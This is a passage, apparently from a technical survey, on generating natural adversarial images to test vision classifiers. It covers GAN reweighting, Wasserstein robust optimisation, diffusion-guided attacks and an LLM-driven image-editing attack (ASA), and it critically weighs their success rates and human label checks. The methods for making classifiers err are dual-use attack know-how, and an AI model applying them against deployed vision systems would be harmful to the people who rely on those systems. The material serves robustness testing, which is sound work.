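Transfer is high throughout, and the generator trained against A fools B more often than it fools A. High transfer is plausible because the method uses no gradients and instead imitates examples that are hard for one classifier, many of which are probably hard for other classifiers too. Classifier B may have a higher base error rate, which would explain why all three generators do well against it.

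High transfer can also result from wrong labels. If some of the generated samples really belong to a class other than the intended one, every good classifier will predict that other class, and the test will count these correct predictions as errors. When the same samples appear to fool several unrelated classifiers, testers should check the labels before concluding that the classifiers share a weakness.

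### Editing cars so that a segmentation network misses them

A segmentation network labels each pixel of an image rather than the whole image. Fatras attacked one trained to identify cars, buildings, trees and other categories in aerial photographs of Potsdam, where each pixel covers 5 centimetres. The data contain 9,138 cars, each cut out as an image of 128 by 128 pixels. The generator takes the image $x$, a random vector $z$ and a mask $M$, a central square of 64 by 64 pixels, and returns a new version of the image.

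Besides the critic's score, the generator minimises two further terms:

$$\eta_1 \sum_j \big((1 - M_j)(G(x, M, z)_j - x_j)\big)^2 - \eta_2 \sum_j y_j M_j \log\big(1 - f_j(G(x, M, z))\big) .$$

The sums run over pixels. The first term penalises any change outside the mask. In the second term, $y_j$ is 1 on car pixels and 0 elsewhere, and $f_j$ is the probability the network assigns to "car" at pixel $j$. A car pixel adds 2.3 to this term if that probability is 90%, but only 0.1 if it is 10%. Fatras set both constants to 1.

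He prints the second term with $f$ applied to the original image $x$. The generator can't change $f(x)$, so that term would give it no training signal, and the formula above uses the edited image instead. To lower the corrected term by ordinary training, the tester needs the gradient of the network's output with respect to the edited pixels, which requires white-box access. The abstract of *Generating natural adversarial Remote Sensing Images* describes the setting as black-box, with only the network's prediction score available. The reweighting fits that description, but the editing attack fits it only if the tester estimates those gradients from queries.

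The edits lowered the network's accuracy from 76.2% to 48.1% on Potsdam and from 75.8% to 45.3% on a second town, Vaihingen. Fatras also shows failures, which he says were infrequent. Some heavy edits spoiled the picture, and other edits improved the segmentation. Training on Vaihingen was unstable, and he suggests tuning $\eta_2$ for long runs.

### What 74 people saw

To evaluate these edits with people, Fatras drew 50 Potsdam images with cars and 50 without, then edited copies of the 50 with cars, for a total of 150 images. Each of 74 participants saw 12 images: 5 with unaltered cars, 5 edited and 2 without cars. They reported whether they saw a car and how confident they were.

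| | Original, with car | Edited | Without car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network accuracy, Potsdam | 76.2% | 48.1% | not tested |
| Human accuracy, Potsdam | 91.8% | 83.5% | 94.5% |
| Mean human confidence | 2.52 | 2.24 | 2.23 |

The network lost 28 points and the participants lost 8. Fatras concludes that the edits affected the network far more than people and that the examples are convincing. This comparison is much better evidence than the band averages, because people were asked what the images showed. With about 370 answers for each kind of car image, the human drop is unlikely to be due to chance, although people gave several of those answers for each image.

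Participants recognised the car in 83.5% of the edited images, but the edits doubled their error rate, from 8.2% on the originals to 16.5%. In some images, the generator had apparently fooled the network by removing the car.

The two accuracies also measure different things. The network had to mark the car's pixels, while people only had to say whether there was a car. Fatras assumes that anyone who can detect a car could also outline it easily. But suppose the edit paints road over the front half of a car. People would still answer yes. A network that correctly marks only the remaining half would lose accuracy if the scoring uses the original outline. To rule this out, people would have to outline the cars in the edited images.

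A robustness test also needs the share of images where people saw the car and the network missed it. This share can't be computed from the averages alone. It requires pairing the human and network answers for each image.

### The attack on a car detector

A detector draws a box around each object it finds in an image. Fatras attacked YOLOv3, a widely used detector from 2018, after training it to find cars in the Potsdam images. It found 99.5% of the cars, but the task was easy because any detection counted, wherever the box was.

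The detector made so few errors that the reweighted data alone would have given the GAN too little to learn from. So Fatras first trained an ordinary Wasserstein GAN on all the car images, including the detector's test set, and then continued training it on the reweighted data. The generator makes whole images from random vectors rather than editing existing ones.

| Source of the images | Share in which YOLOv3 finds no car |
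|---|---|
| Real images | 0.5% |
| Ordinary Wasserstein GAN | 2.6% ± 0.94 |
| ARWGAN | 7.8% ± 2.5 |

ARWGAN raises the error rate by 7.3 points compared with real images. The control, an ordinary GAN trained without weights, raises it by 2.1 points, presumably because some of its images are poor. This leaves 5.2 points attributable to the reweighting and the additional training. ARWGAN's result is three times the control's, which is a real effect if the images show cars.

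Nobody tested that assumption for these images, since the 74 participants judged only the edited ones. Fatras writes that ARWGAN's images look better than the real images YOLOv3 missed, and shows a few of each. When a detector is 99.5% accurate, a generator can raise the detector's error rate by producing either unusual cars or things that aren't quite cars. Telling them apart requires people to label the whole 7.8% and a sample of the rest.

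The latent search by Song and colleagues failed on YOLOv3 because it relies on an auxiliary classifier to recognise the car that the attacked network misses. Here the auxiliary classifier was always worse at finding cars than YOLOv3, and YOLOv3 detected the car in every image where the auxiliary classifier did. ARWGAN avoids this problem because it needs no auxiliary classifier, but it also has no way to check whether the car is still in the image.

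### Few errors and wrong labels

If the detector missed 0.5% of the 9,138 cars, the generator had about 46 errors to learn from. Soft weights soften this limit but can't remove it. Suppose the classifier errs on a share $e$ of $n$ examples and the tester wants errors to carry a share $q$ of the weight. The effective sample size is largest when all errors have equal weight and so do all correct cases, which gives

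$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{q^2/e + (1-q)^2/(1-e)} .$$

With 10,000 examples and a target of $q = 66\%$, the reweighted data are equivalent to about 3,900 equally weighted examples if the base error rate is 18%, about 1,130 if it is 5%, and about 115 if it is 0.5%. At 0.5%, a GAN may memorise the errors or generate only a few distinct images. The method therefore works best on weak classifiers, for which a tester can find many errors without it.

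Starting from an ordinary GAN helps because the generator has already learned what cars look like from all the data, and needs the errors only to learn how they differ. Lowering $w$ also helps, but reduces the success rate. Collecting more labelled data where the classifier fails is better than either, if the tester has the resources.

Mislabelled examples also get large weights here, and they do more harm to a GAN than to a weighted test score. In a weighted score, a tree mislabelled as healthy grass is one bad example that a person can find and remove. But the generator can turn it into hundreds of new trees, all with "grass" as the intended label and counted as successful adversarial inputs.

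*Inference via robust optimal transportation* (2023) shows that a Wasserstein GAN readily reproduces contamination in its training data. When the data included 3,000 or 6,000 negatives (images with light and dark reversed), the ordinary Wasserstein GAN produced many obvious negatives. Three variants designed to resist outliers produced fewer. They are not an obvious remedy here because they give unusual data less influence, and a genuine hard case, such as a rare type of car, may look as unusual as a mistake. People can tell the two apart, so the tester should have people relabel the most heavily weighted examples before training the GAN.

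### Where new errors come from

A generator that fitted the weighted data perfectly would produce only the collected examples, in proportion to their weights, so it would find no new errors. Sampling the data with the same weights would give the same result without training a generator. Even a generator that learned the full population behind the sample would produce only more of the same kinds of error. If none of the grass examples is in shadow, for instance, the weights can't reveal a weakness on shaded grass.

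Anything new therefore comes from the generator's failure to copy the examples, mostly from filling in between them. For example, given a seven with a short crossbar and one with a long crossbar, the generator can produce a seven with a medium crossbar, which is realistic and perhaps missing from the collection. But it can also produce an image that nobody would write, such as a seven with two faint crossbars at different heights. When there are fewer errors, the gaps between them are wider and the critic has fewer examples for judging what belongs there, so the generated images are more novel but less certain to be realistic.

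One way to measure how much the GAN adds is to hide half of the misclassified examples, train on the other half, and check whether the generator produces anything close to the hidden ones. If it does, it has learned something about errors it wasn't trained on. If its outputs all lie close to the training errors, it has mostly copied them. Outputs far from every real example, including the hidden ones, should go to human labellers first.

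### Generators that learn a worst-case distribution

Burnel and colleagues fix the weights before training the generator. Other researchers let a generative model look for the worst distribution itself, usually to train a better classifier and not to test a finished one. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Bad Data via Generation*, start from the problem

$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{Q:\, d_W(Q, \hat{P}) \leq \epsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim Q}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big] .$$

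The classifier $f_\theta$ should do as well as possible on its worst-case distribution $Q$ within a Wasserstein distance $\epsilon$ of the empirical distribution $\hat{P}$. Limiting the KL divergence from $\hat{P}$ instead would only allow the collected examples to be reweighted, because any other input would make the divergence infinite. The Wasserstein distance measures how far the data have to move, so limiting it also allows new inputs near the collected ones.

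Nobody can search all such distributions directly. Guo and colleagues replace the strict limit with a price $\lambda$ per unit of distance and let a generator stand for $Q$. Three networks then train together. The critic estimates the distance between generated and real data, the classifier learns from the generated data, and the generator maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big] - \lambda \, d_W(Q, \hat{P}) .$$

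A large $\lambda$ keeps the generator close to the real data, and a small one puts more weight on raising the loss. Unlike the method by Burnel and colleagues, this one requires the classifier's gradients to train the generator, and the classifier changes throughout training.

The rationale is that if the true distribution lies within the distance $\epsilon$, the classifier's loss on it can't exceed the worst-case loss. This bound requires the exact worst case, but a trained generator only approximates it, and the loss on that approximation may be lower. A low loss against the generator therefore doesn't guarantee a low loss on the true distribution.

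In one set of experiments, Guo and colleagues made the training data uneven, with up to 100 times as many images in the largest class as in the smallest. The table compares the test accuracy of four training methods. DAGAN adds images from a GAN that doesn't use the classifier, and the class-balanced loss weights each class based on its number of examples.

| Data, largest to smallest class | Ordinary training | DAGAN | Guo and colleagues | Class-balanced loss |
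|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 100 to 1 | 89.8% | 89.9% | 92.7% | 92.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 100 to 1 | 79.9% | 77.6% | 83.1% | 83.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 20 to 1 | 81.5% | 70.3% | 81.9% | 84.4% |

The generator trained against the classifier clearly does better than one trained independently of it. But the class-balanced loss, which needs no generator, does better still in all three rows and in the three milder cases that Guo and colleagues also tested. When a tester knows what is wrong with the data, weights chosen for that defect are simpler and at least as good. Guo and colleagues point out that their method isn't tailored to one defect. It also raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.3 to 2.3 points when they added noise to 70% of the test images, with negligible loss on clean images.

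The result depends on how far the generated distribution may move from the real data. On uneven CIFAR-10 data, Guo and colleagues varied $1/\lambda$, which they treat as the radius $\epsilon$, from 0.01 to 2 and found that 0.3 worked best. Much smaller values gave nearly the same classifier as ordinary training, while values that were too large lowered accuracy sharply, because the generator could then fool the classifier with low-quality images. A developer can choose the radius by measuring accuracy on real validation data, but a tester can't choose it by error rate, because a more distant distribution always gives a higher one. Only human labels can show when the generated images no longer match their assigned labels.

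*Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig, 2021) uses a generative model for text in a similar game but doesn't train the classifier on generated text. The generative model learns from real sentences weighted exponentially by the classifier's loss, much as the GAN of Burnel and colleagues learns from weighted spectra. Each sentence's training weight is the ratio of its probability under this model to its probability under a model of the ordinary data. Because the sentences and labels are real, realism is not a concern, but the method can't expose the classifier to anything outside the collection. The generative model smooths the weights, so similar sentences get similar weights and a single mislabelled one is less likely to dominate.

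Newer work replaces the GAN with other generative models. *Flow-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) uses a flow, an invertible network that moves each real example along a continuous path to one on which the classifier does worse, again under a Wasserstein limit. Because each output comes from a known real example, a tester can show people both and ask whether the label still applies. This comparison is impossible with ARWGAN, which generates each image from a random vector.

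## Steering diffusion models and image editors toward errors

Burnel and colleagues weight the data and then train a GAN on them. A diffusion model can instead learn from unweighted images, and the tester steers it toward the classifier's mistakes during generation. Large pretrained diffusion models already exist for photographs, so most testers don't have to train one. A newer attack uses written instructions to an image editor and needs no gradients.

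### How a diffusion model makes an image

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, a program takes a clean image $x_0$ and mixes it with random noise $\varepsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\, \varepsilon .$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 at the first noise level to nearly 0 at the last, $T$, where almost nothing of the image remains. A network $\varepsilon_\theta$ receives the noisy image and the noise level and learns to predict $\varepsilon$. Its prediction also gives an estimate of the clean image:

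$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\, \varepsilon_\theta(x_t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}} .$$

Estimates of the clean image are rough when the input is very noisy. For example, a pixel with brightness 0.5 and noise of 1 has a noisy value of $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 1 = 1.0$ at $\bar\alpha_t = 0.64$. If the network predicts noise of 0.9, the estimate is $(1.0 - 0.54)/0.8 = 0.575$, close to the true 0.5. At $\bar\alpha_t = 0.01$, the same error of 0.1 in the predicted noise moves the estimate by about 1, the whole range from black to white.

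To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and works back through the noise levels. At each step it draws a slightly cleaner image $x_{t-1}$ from a Gaussian with mean $\mu_\theta(x_t)$, which it computes from the predicted noise, and a small variance $\sigma_t^2$. The early steps determine the image's layout, and the last steps determine its details.

Stable Diffusion and many other models run these steps on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder then turns into pixels. A sampling method called DDIM leaves out the randomness, so a tester can run the steps approximately in reverse to find the starting noise from which the model would reproduce a given photograph. This reverse process serves the same purpose as the inverter that Zhao and colleagues trained for their GAN.

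### Adding the classifier's gradient

Dhariwal and Nichol introduced classifier guidance in 2021 to make a diffusion model produce images of a requested class. After each denoising step, the sampler shifts the image in the direction that raises a classifier's confidence in that class. An attack uses two different labels. For example, the tester has the diffusion model generate a 3 while following the attacked classifier's gradient toward 8.

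Huang and Tang (2025), in *ScoreAdv*, first take an ordinary denoising step toward the requested label, which gives $\bar{x}_{t-1}$. They then compute

$$\tilde{x}_{t-1} = \bar{x}_{t-1} + s \, \sigma_t^2 \, \nabla \log p_f(y_t \mid \bar{x}_{t-1}) ,$$

where $p_f$ is the attacked classifier's probability, $y_t$ is the wrong label that the tester wants, and $s$ sets the strength of the guidance (0.3 in their experiments).

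The formula comes from multiplying two functions. An unguided step draws from a Gaussian, and the attack multiplies its density by $p_f(y_t \mid x)^s$. Near the mean $\mu$, the logarithm of this factor is roughly a straight line with slope $sg$, where $g$ is the gradient. For a single pixel, completing the square gives

$$-\frac{(x - \mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + s g (x - \mu) = -\frac{(x - \mu - \sigma^2 s g)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant} .$$

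The result is a Gaussian of the same width with its mean moved by $\sigma^2 s g$. With $\sigma^2 = 0.01$, $s = 0.3$ and $g = 5$, the pixel moves by 0.015. Hundreds of such shifts can change the classifier's prediction, while the denoising between them keeps pulling the picture back toward images that are likely under the diffusion model.

### What ideal guidance would sample

If every step were exact, the finished images would follow the distribution

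$$p_{\text{adv}}(x) \propto p(x) \, e^{w s(x)} ,$$

where $p(x)$ is the distribution of the unguided model, $s(x)$ is now the attack score of a finished image, and $w$ is the strength. These are the exponential weights derived earlier for test data, applied to everything the model can generate instead of $n$ collected examples. If the score is the logarithm of the wrong label's probability, the weight is that probability raised to the power $w$.

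Suppose 99% of the 3s that a model generates are plain, and the classifier gives "8" a probability of 0.01 on them. The other 1% have nearly closed loops, and the classifier gives "8" a probability of 0.9 on those. At $w = 1$, the nearly closed 3s make up 48% of the weighted distribution, and at $w = 2$ they make up 99%. No weight can produce an image that has zero probability under the model, but a diffusion model gives almost any image some tiny probability. A large $w$ can therefore also produce a real 8, which the model would otherwise almost never generate when asked for a 3.

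At step $t$, exact guidance would average $e^{ws}$ over all the finished images that $x_t$ could still become. Practical methods instead evaluate the classifier once, usually on the estimate $\hat{x}_0$ or on the noisy image itself. The estimate is a blend of the possible finished images, and a classifier may respond to it quite differently than to each of those images.

Classifiers usually learn from clean images, so using the noisy image distorts the guidance, as Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*. They therefore mix the clean estimate with the original photograph, giving the photograph more weight when there is more noise. Huang and Tang use the clean estimate for the same reason when they attack face recognition, but they use the noisy image when they attack classifiers and don't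 explain the difference.

The straight-line approximation is also accurate only for small shifts, so strong guidance makes it less accurate. Finally, many attacks do more than sample. Huang and Tang adjust the starting noise after each finished image, run the whole process three times, and keep the images that the classifier gives the target label. As with a latent search, the resulting success rate doesn't measure how common such failures are.

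### Fooling the classifier or staying close

Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2023), in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*, apply the same idea to a given photograph $x_{\text{ori}}$. They sample from

$$p_{\text{adv}}(x) \propto \underbrace{e^{-c f(x, \, y_t)}}_{\text{victim term}} \times \underbrace{p_{\text{dis}}(x \mid x_{\text{ori}})}_{\text{closeness term}} .$$

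Here $f$ is the attack loss, which is low when the classifier outputs the target label. The victim term is therefore large for images that fool the classifier, and the closeness term is large for images like the original. If the closeness term is a Gaussian around the original, the method matches the standard attack that adds a penalty on the perturbation's squared length to the attack loss, except that it draws random samples instead of searching for a single best image.

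Zhang, Zhang and Wischik replace the Gaussian with a generative model fitted around the original image. They either train a model on copies of the image altered in ways the tester believes preserve its meaning, such as rotation, scaling and mild distortion, or fine-tune a pretrained diffusion model on the image. Training on altered copies makes the tester's assumptions about the label explicit, so others can dispute them. With fine-tuning, the assumptions depend on what the pretrained model learned.

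Samples come from where the two terms overlap. For example, both terms might be Gaussians on a line with a standard deviation of 1, one centred on the original image at 0 and the victim term centred at 6, on the images that the classifier most confidently mislabels. Their product is centred at 3, three standard deviations from each centre, so a typical sample neither closely resembles the original nor strongly fools the classifier. A larger $c$ narrows the victim term and moves the samples toward 6.

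The trade-off becomes harder as the classifier becomes more robust. When Zhang, Zhang and Wischik sampled from the victim term alone, an ordinary digit classifier gave indistinct shapes, but an adversarially trained one gave readable digits of the target class. Images that such a classifier confidently labels as 8 tend to look like an 8. The samples from the product showed traces of both digits. An attack on a robust classifier can therefore reach its target class by changing the image's true label.

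Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-based Adversarial Attack*, try to ease the trade-off by widening the closeness term. They replace the single photograph with a collection of images of the same subject, such as one corgi in different poses. They fine-tune an image generator on the collection and have GPT-4o, OpenAI's multimodal model, write prompts for further settings. In the example on the line, raising the closeness term's standard deviation to 3 moves the centre of the product to 5.4. That is 0.6 from the images that fool the classifier, but only 1.8 of the new standard deviations from the original. Zhang and colleagues prove that widening the closeness term lowers the KL divergence between the two terms, as long as images from the victim term lie farther from the centre, on average, than those from the closeness term.

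The improvement depends on counting more pictures as close. This is legitimate if all the pictures in the wider distribution still show the same corgi, but the KL divergence does not measure whether they do. The output is also a new picture, so people have no single original to compare it with.

Fazlija and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-50 using 2,966 photographs it had classified correctly. Zhang, Zhang and Wischik's method succeeded on 8.1% of them. Two other diffusion attacks, DiffAttack and ACA, succeeded on 45.2% and 42.8%, but people noticed their changes more easily.

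### Six designs

AdvDiff (Dai, Liang and Xiao, 2024) makes new images from random noise and guides the denoising toward a wrong label. NatADiff (Collins, Vice and colleagues, ICLR 2026) also starts from noise, but steers toward the region where the true and wrong classes meet, which should help the images fool other networks. Images near that boundary may show features of both classes, so human labels are especially important for this method. ScoreAdv starts from noise too, but at each step it can copy in the parts of a reference photograph that a map marks as most important to the classifier.

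The other three designs edit an existing photograph, after running the denoising steps backwards to find its starting noise or an intermediate version. DiffAttack, by Jianqi Chen and colleagues, alters the intermediate version and uses the diffusion model's attention maps to preserve the picture's structure. These maps record which parts of the image the model relates to each other and to the words of the prompt. ACA, by Zhaoyu Chen and colleagues, alters the starting noise. Computing the gradient through every denoising step would take a lot of memory, so ACA computes the gradient at the finished image, rescales it, and applies it directly to the noise.

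Jiang and colleagues found that even slight changes to the starting noise can alter a picture's content. Their method, Adversary Preferences Alignment (APA), therefore works in two stages:

1. **Similarity.** Fine-tune a small set of added parameters on the one photograph, so that the diffusion model reproduces it even from disturbed noise.
2. **Attack.** Adjust the starting noise to raise a classifier's loss on the finished image, and add guidance during the last ten denoising steps.

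The name comes from preference alignment, in which developers tune a generative model to what people like. Here the preferences are an attacker's.

All six designs need gradients from the attacked classifier or a substitute model. The table gives white-box success rates on an undefended ResNet-50. The rates for ACA and APA come from Jiang and colleagues, and the others come from Huang and Tang.

| Method | What it alters | Where the classifier's gradient enters | Success |
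|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDiff | A new image as it forms | Denoising steps | 92.1% |
| NatADiff | A new image as it forms | Denoising steps | 96.2% |
| ScoreAdv | A new image, with optional parts of a photograph | Denoising steps and starting noise | 97.6% |
| DiffAttack | The hidden version of a photograph | Hidden version | 87.0% |
| ACA | The starting noise of a photograph | Finished image | 88.3% |
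| APA | The starting noise, after fine-tuning | Finished image and last ten steps | 99.7% |

These figures cannot be used to rank the attacks, because Jiang and colleagues count every misclassified image, including the 7.0% that ResNet-50 gets wrong without an attack, while Huang and Tang describe their attacks as targeted. High rates are also not unusual on this network, since ordinary PGD reached 94.4% in Huang and Tang's comparison. In their supplementary results, another diffusion attack, AdvAD, had a higher success rate on ResNet-50 (98.6%) and a higher structural similarity to the originals (0.887, against 0.832 for ScoreAdv), so their claim that ScoreAdv is superior in both success and image quality is too strong.

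Attacks differ more when the tester tries the images on other classifiers. ScoreAdv images made with ResNet-50 succeeded on nine other classifiers 51.2% of the time on average, compared with 49.7% for AdvDiff and 23.8% for PGD. These rates probably include any wrong label, because plain PGD is unlikely to make unseen networks output one particular label out of 1,000 that often. If so, they also include the networks' base error rates.

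APA images made with ResNet-50 fooled nine other networks 88.0% of the time. As a control, Jiang and colleagues reconstructed the photographs with the fine-tuned model without attacking them. The average error was 7.6% on these reconstructions and 6.8% on the originals, so almost all of the 88% is due to the attack rather than to flaws in the reconstruction.

In the APA experiments, white-box success was also a poor guide to transfer. Different versions of APA succeeded on ResNet-50 between 92.1% and 99.7% of the time, but their transfer rates ranged from 48.3% to 88.0%. The best version computed the gradient through all the denoising steps instead of using ACA's shortcut. A version that changed the text prompt's internal representation instead of the starting noise kept the images closer to the originals (a structural similarity of 0.82 instead of 0.69), but its transfer rate was only 62.1%.

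APA's advantage did not extend to every defence. With a vision transformer as the stand-in, APA fooled a different, adversarially trained transformer 42.1% of the time, compared with 51.1% for ACA. Jiang and colleagues assessed their images with automatic measures and a visual comparison of examples, so people still need to confirm the images' labels.

### The Adversarial Scenario Attack

Song, Go and Jung (2026), in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, search over written editing instructions, which they call scenarios, for edits that make a black-box classifier err. Their Adversarial Scenario Attack (ASA) needs the classifier's scores but no gradients or special training. It also needs no stand-in classifier, so it doesn't rely on images that fool one model also fooling another. Two existing models carry out the attack. Gemma 4 E4B, a language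 model that accepts images, writes the instructions, the image editor FLUX.2 [klein] applies them, and Gemma checks the results.

1. The language model receives the photograph, its correct label and the history of earlier attempts. It proposes three edits, one each to the background, the weather or atmosphere, and the material or colour. Its instructions forbid replacing the main object or inserting one from another class.
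2. The editor applies each proposal to the original photograph.
3. The classifier scores the results. ASA ranks them by their margin, the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the correct one. A positive margin means an error.
4. If there is an error, the language model compares the edited image with the original. It checks whether the edit is plausible, whether the main subject is still the same, and whether anything else has changed. If it accepts the image, the search ends. If it rejects it, its reason goes into the history.
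5. If no edit succeeds, ASA adds the others to the best one in turn and keeps each combination only if the margin rises.
6. In the next round, the language model writes more specific versions of the best edit and avoids what the worse ones had in common.

Suppose a classifier scores the correct breed of a dog in a photo at 0.90 and the runner-up at 0.05. The margin, which is the runner-up's score minus the correct breed's, is −0.85. Adding fog changes the scores to 0.50 and 0.30, for a margin of −0.20, and a snowy background gives a margin of −0.35. Fog and snow together might give scores of 0.35 and 0.40, for a margin of 0.05, and the image then goes to the verifier.

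Scoring an image uses one query, and the limit is 100 queries per photograph. Song, Go and Jung tested ASA on 1,000 ImageNet-style images against four earlier attacks that use generative models or learned attack patterns, all with the same query limit. DIFAttack in the next table is a query-based method and is different from DiffAttack, although one of the paper's tables has the names mixed up. MambaVision is a newer type of network that combines transformer layers with another way of processing sequences.

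| Attack | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt | Swin | MambaVision | Adversarially trained Inception-v3 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvFlow | 18.6% | 5.8% | 4.1% | 3.4% | 22.6% | 132 |
| DIFAttack | 46.7% | 17.2% | 23.9% | 17.2% | 36.2% | 198 |
| CGAttack | 44.0% | 22.2% | 19.5% | 13.4% | 51.8% | 730 |
| MCGAttack | 82.6% | 49.4% | 23.8% | 20.9% | 52.8% | 1,052 |
| ASA | 94.1% | 87.2% | 89.3% | 77.9% | 97.7% | 26 |

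ASA's successful searches took 9.1 queries on average for ResNet-50 and 13.8 for ConvNeXt, a convolutional network from 2022. MCGAttack needed 4.2 queries on ResNet-50, but more than ASA on the other networks. Adversarial training gave Inception-v3 little protection, as with the generated digits earlier.

The comparison favours ASA because most of the earlier attacks were designed for perturbations with a pixel limit, while ASA may replace everything behind the main object. The limit of 100 queries also hurts AdvFlow most, since it normally needs many. The table therefore shows that large edits cause errors quickly, but not how much of the difference comes from ASA's search.

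The denominator isn't clear either. The reported 87.22% for ConvNeXt can't be a share of 1,000 images, because such a percentage would have at most one decimal place. Song, Go and Jung may have excluded images that the classifier already got wrong, which would be sensible, but they don't say so.

To avoid one kind of false success, they count an attack as a failure if the instruction names another ImageNet class and the classifier outputs that class. This rule may not catch every case. An instruction to put a dog on a beach doesn't name the ImageNet class "seashore", but if the classifier outputs "seashore", that label would correctly describe part of the picture.

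ASA's images also transfer to other classifiers, though less well than those from the best gradient-based attacks. Images made against ConvNeXt fooled eleven networks, including ConvNeXt itself, 56.9% of the time on average. DiffAttack reached 76.3% and ACA 65.0%.

### Do the edits look natural?

The evidence that ASA's edits look natural comes from the language model's judgments and automatic scores, and the main text reports no human study. Measured by features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels, the similarity of ASA's images to the originals was 0.78 to 0.80, higher than DiffAttack's and much higher than ACA's. DiffAttack did better than ASA in two of three comparisons on FID, which measures the distance between collections of images. ASA ranked among the top three attacks on three of five measures of image quality that don't require an original image.

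None of these scores measures whether people would still give the picture its original label. The verifier comes closer because it checks the main subject, but it uses the same language model that wrote the edit, which may miss the same problems both times.

Fazlija and colleagues give another reason for caution. They asked GPT-4o to rate single images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). It gave images altered by Zhang, Zhang and Wischik's attack an average of +0.50, while people gave them −0.52. It correctly rated only 29% of them negative. ASA's verifier is a different model with an easier task, because it sees the original alongside the edit. Its error rate could be much lower, but the reported results don't show whether it is. A search that stops at the first accepted image will also tend to find images that the verifier wrongly accepts.

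### Reusing the instructions

Song, Go and Jung tested whether an edit that worked on one photograph would also work on others of the same class. They applied the instructions found in the first experiment, unchanged, to 21,500 new images, 50 from each of 430 ImageNet classes. They divided the number of errors by all 21,500 images, counting zero errors for any class where ASA had found no instruction.

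| Instructions found against | Error on that classifier | Error on ResNet-50 | Average over 11 classifiers | Average with unguided instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | 36.7% | 49.5% | 43.4% | 31.1% |
| ConvNeXt | 34.6% | 50.1% | 43.8% | 31.3% |
| ViM | 39.4% | 47.3% | 41.8% | 26.7% |

ViM is a vision network related to MambaVision. The last column comes from a version of ASA without the structured proposals, the feedback or the combinations.

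Song, Go and Jung conclude that classifiers have reusable vulnerabilities to certain natural changes. The table supports this only in part, because the rates include images the classifiers would have misclassified without any edit. Standard versions of ResNet-50 misclassify roughly a fifth to a quarter of ImageNet's validation images, which could account for nearly half of its 50% rate. The instructions also worked better on ResNet-50 than on the classifiers used to find them, which suggests that much of the result reflects how fragile each network is to editing in general.

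The full search averages 12 to 15 points higher than the unguided version. Some of that gain may come from finding an instruction for more classes, since a class without one counts as zero. A clearer test would measure each classifier's error on the same photographs before editing and after a harmless edit with the same editor. If the difference held up, a developer could use an instruction such as "dogs in fog at dusk", like the description of an error slice, to decide which photographs to collect.

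### When a GAN is still the better choice

For photographs, a pretrained diffusion model or editor is usually the better starting point. It covers more kinds of images than a GAN a tester could train, and diffusion training is less prone to instability and mode collapse. But a GAN makes an image in one pass, while ScoreAdv runs 1,000 denoising steps up to three times.

ASA takes 26 seconds per image on a fast NVIDIA B200 processor, so 1,000 images take more than seven hours. After training, AT-GAN made 1,000 images in 0.2 seconds, though they were much smaller and the hardware was different. If training a GAN takes a day, the GAN is faster than ASA, including training time, after about 3,300 images.

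The other advantage is that a GAN doesn't depend on a large pretrained model. An editor trained on photographs can't alter a spectrum of 48 brightness values, and an instruction such as "add fog" has no obvious meaning for a spectrum. A tester could train a small diffusion model on the spectra, but it would learn from the same limited data as the GAN. The diffusion attacks above were all tested on images, so they give no evidence about which model would do better on spectra.

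## Checking that generated images look real and keep their label

An image that fools a classifier reveals a weakness only if people would still give it the intended label. As evidence that they would, studies often report that a panel thought the images looked unedited, or that a score showed the images as a group resemble the training data. But an image can keep its label, look unedited, or resemble the training data without doing the other two.

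| Image | Looks unmodified? | Belongs to the data's distribution? | Keeps its label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dog under a bright green sky, labelled "dog" | No | No | Yes |
| A crisp house number, generated as a 5, that people read as a 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| An ordinary photo of a car, given to a classifier of animals | Yes | No | No label fits |
| An unedited indoor photo with a strong yellow cast, labelled "sofa" | Perhaps not | Yes | Yes |

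Any claim that the classifier made a mistake depends on the image's label. Whether the image looks unmodified matters if an attacker has to avoid being noticed, and the distribution of the images matters if the tester wants to draw conclusions about ordinary use.

### Realistic images with the wrong label

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, tested validity and label preservation separately. They call an image valid if people can confidently give it a class from the classifier's domain. They collected 100 misclassified digit images for MNIST and 100 for SVHN from each of five test generators, and 20 misclassified ImageNet images from each of four of those generators. The intended label was always "5" for the digits and "pizza" for ImageNet. Two of 220 assessors judged each image, and they could answer that it didn't belong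 to the domain.

In each cell of the table, the first figure is the share of images that people found valid and the second is the share of valid images that kept their label.

| Generator | What it changes | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Pixels: lighting and patches | 81%, 92% | 77%, 79% | 90%, 94% |
| DLFuzz | Pixels: slight noise | 100%, 99% | 96%, 50% | 100%, 95% |
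| Sinvad | A generative model's latent vector | 100%, 58% | 90%, 9% | 60%, 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | A generative model's early layers | 99%, 54% | 81%, 46% | 100%, 100% |
| DeepJanus | A line drawing of the digit | 100%, 93% | 61%, 9% | not tested |

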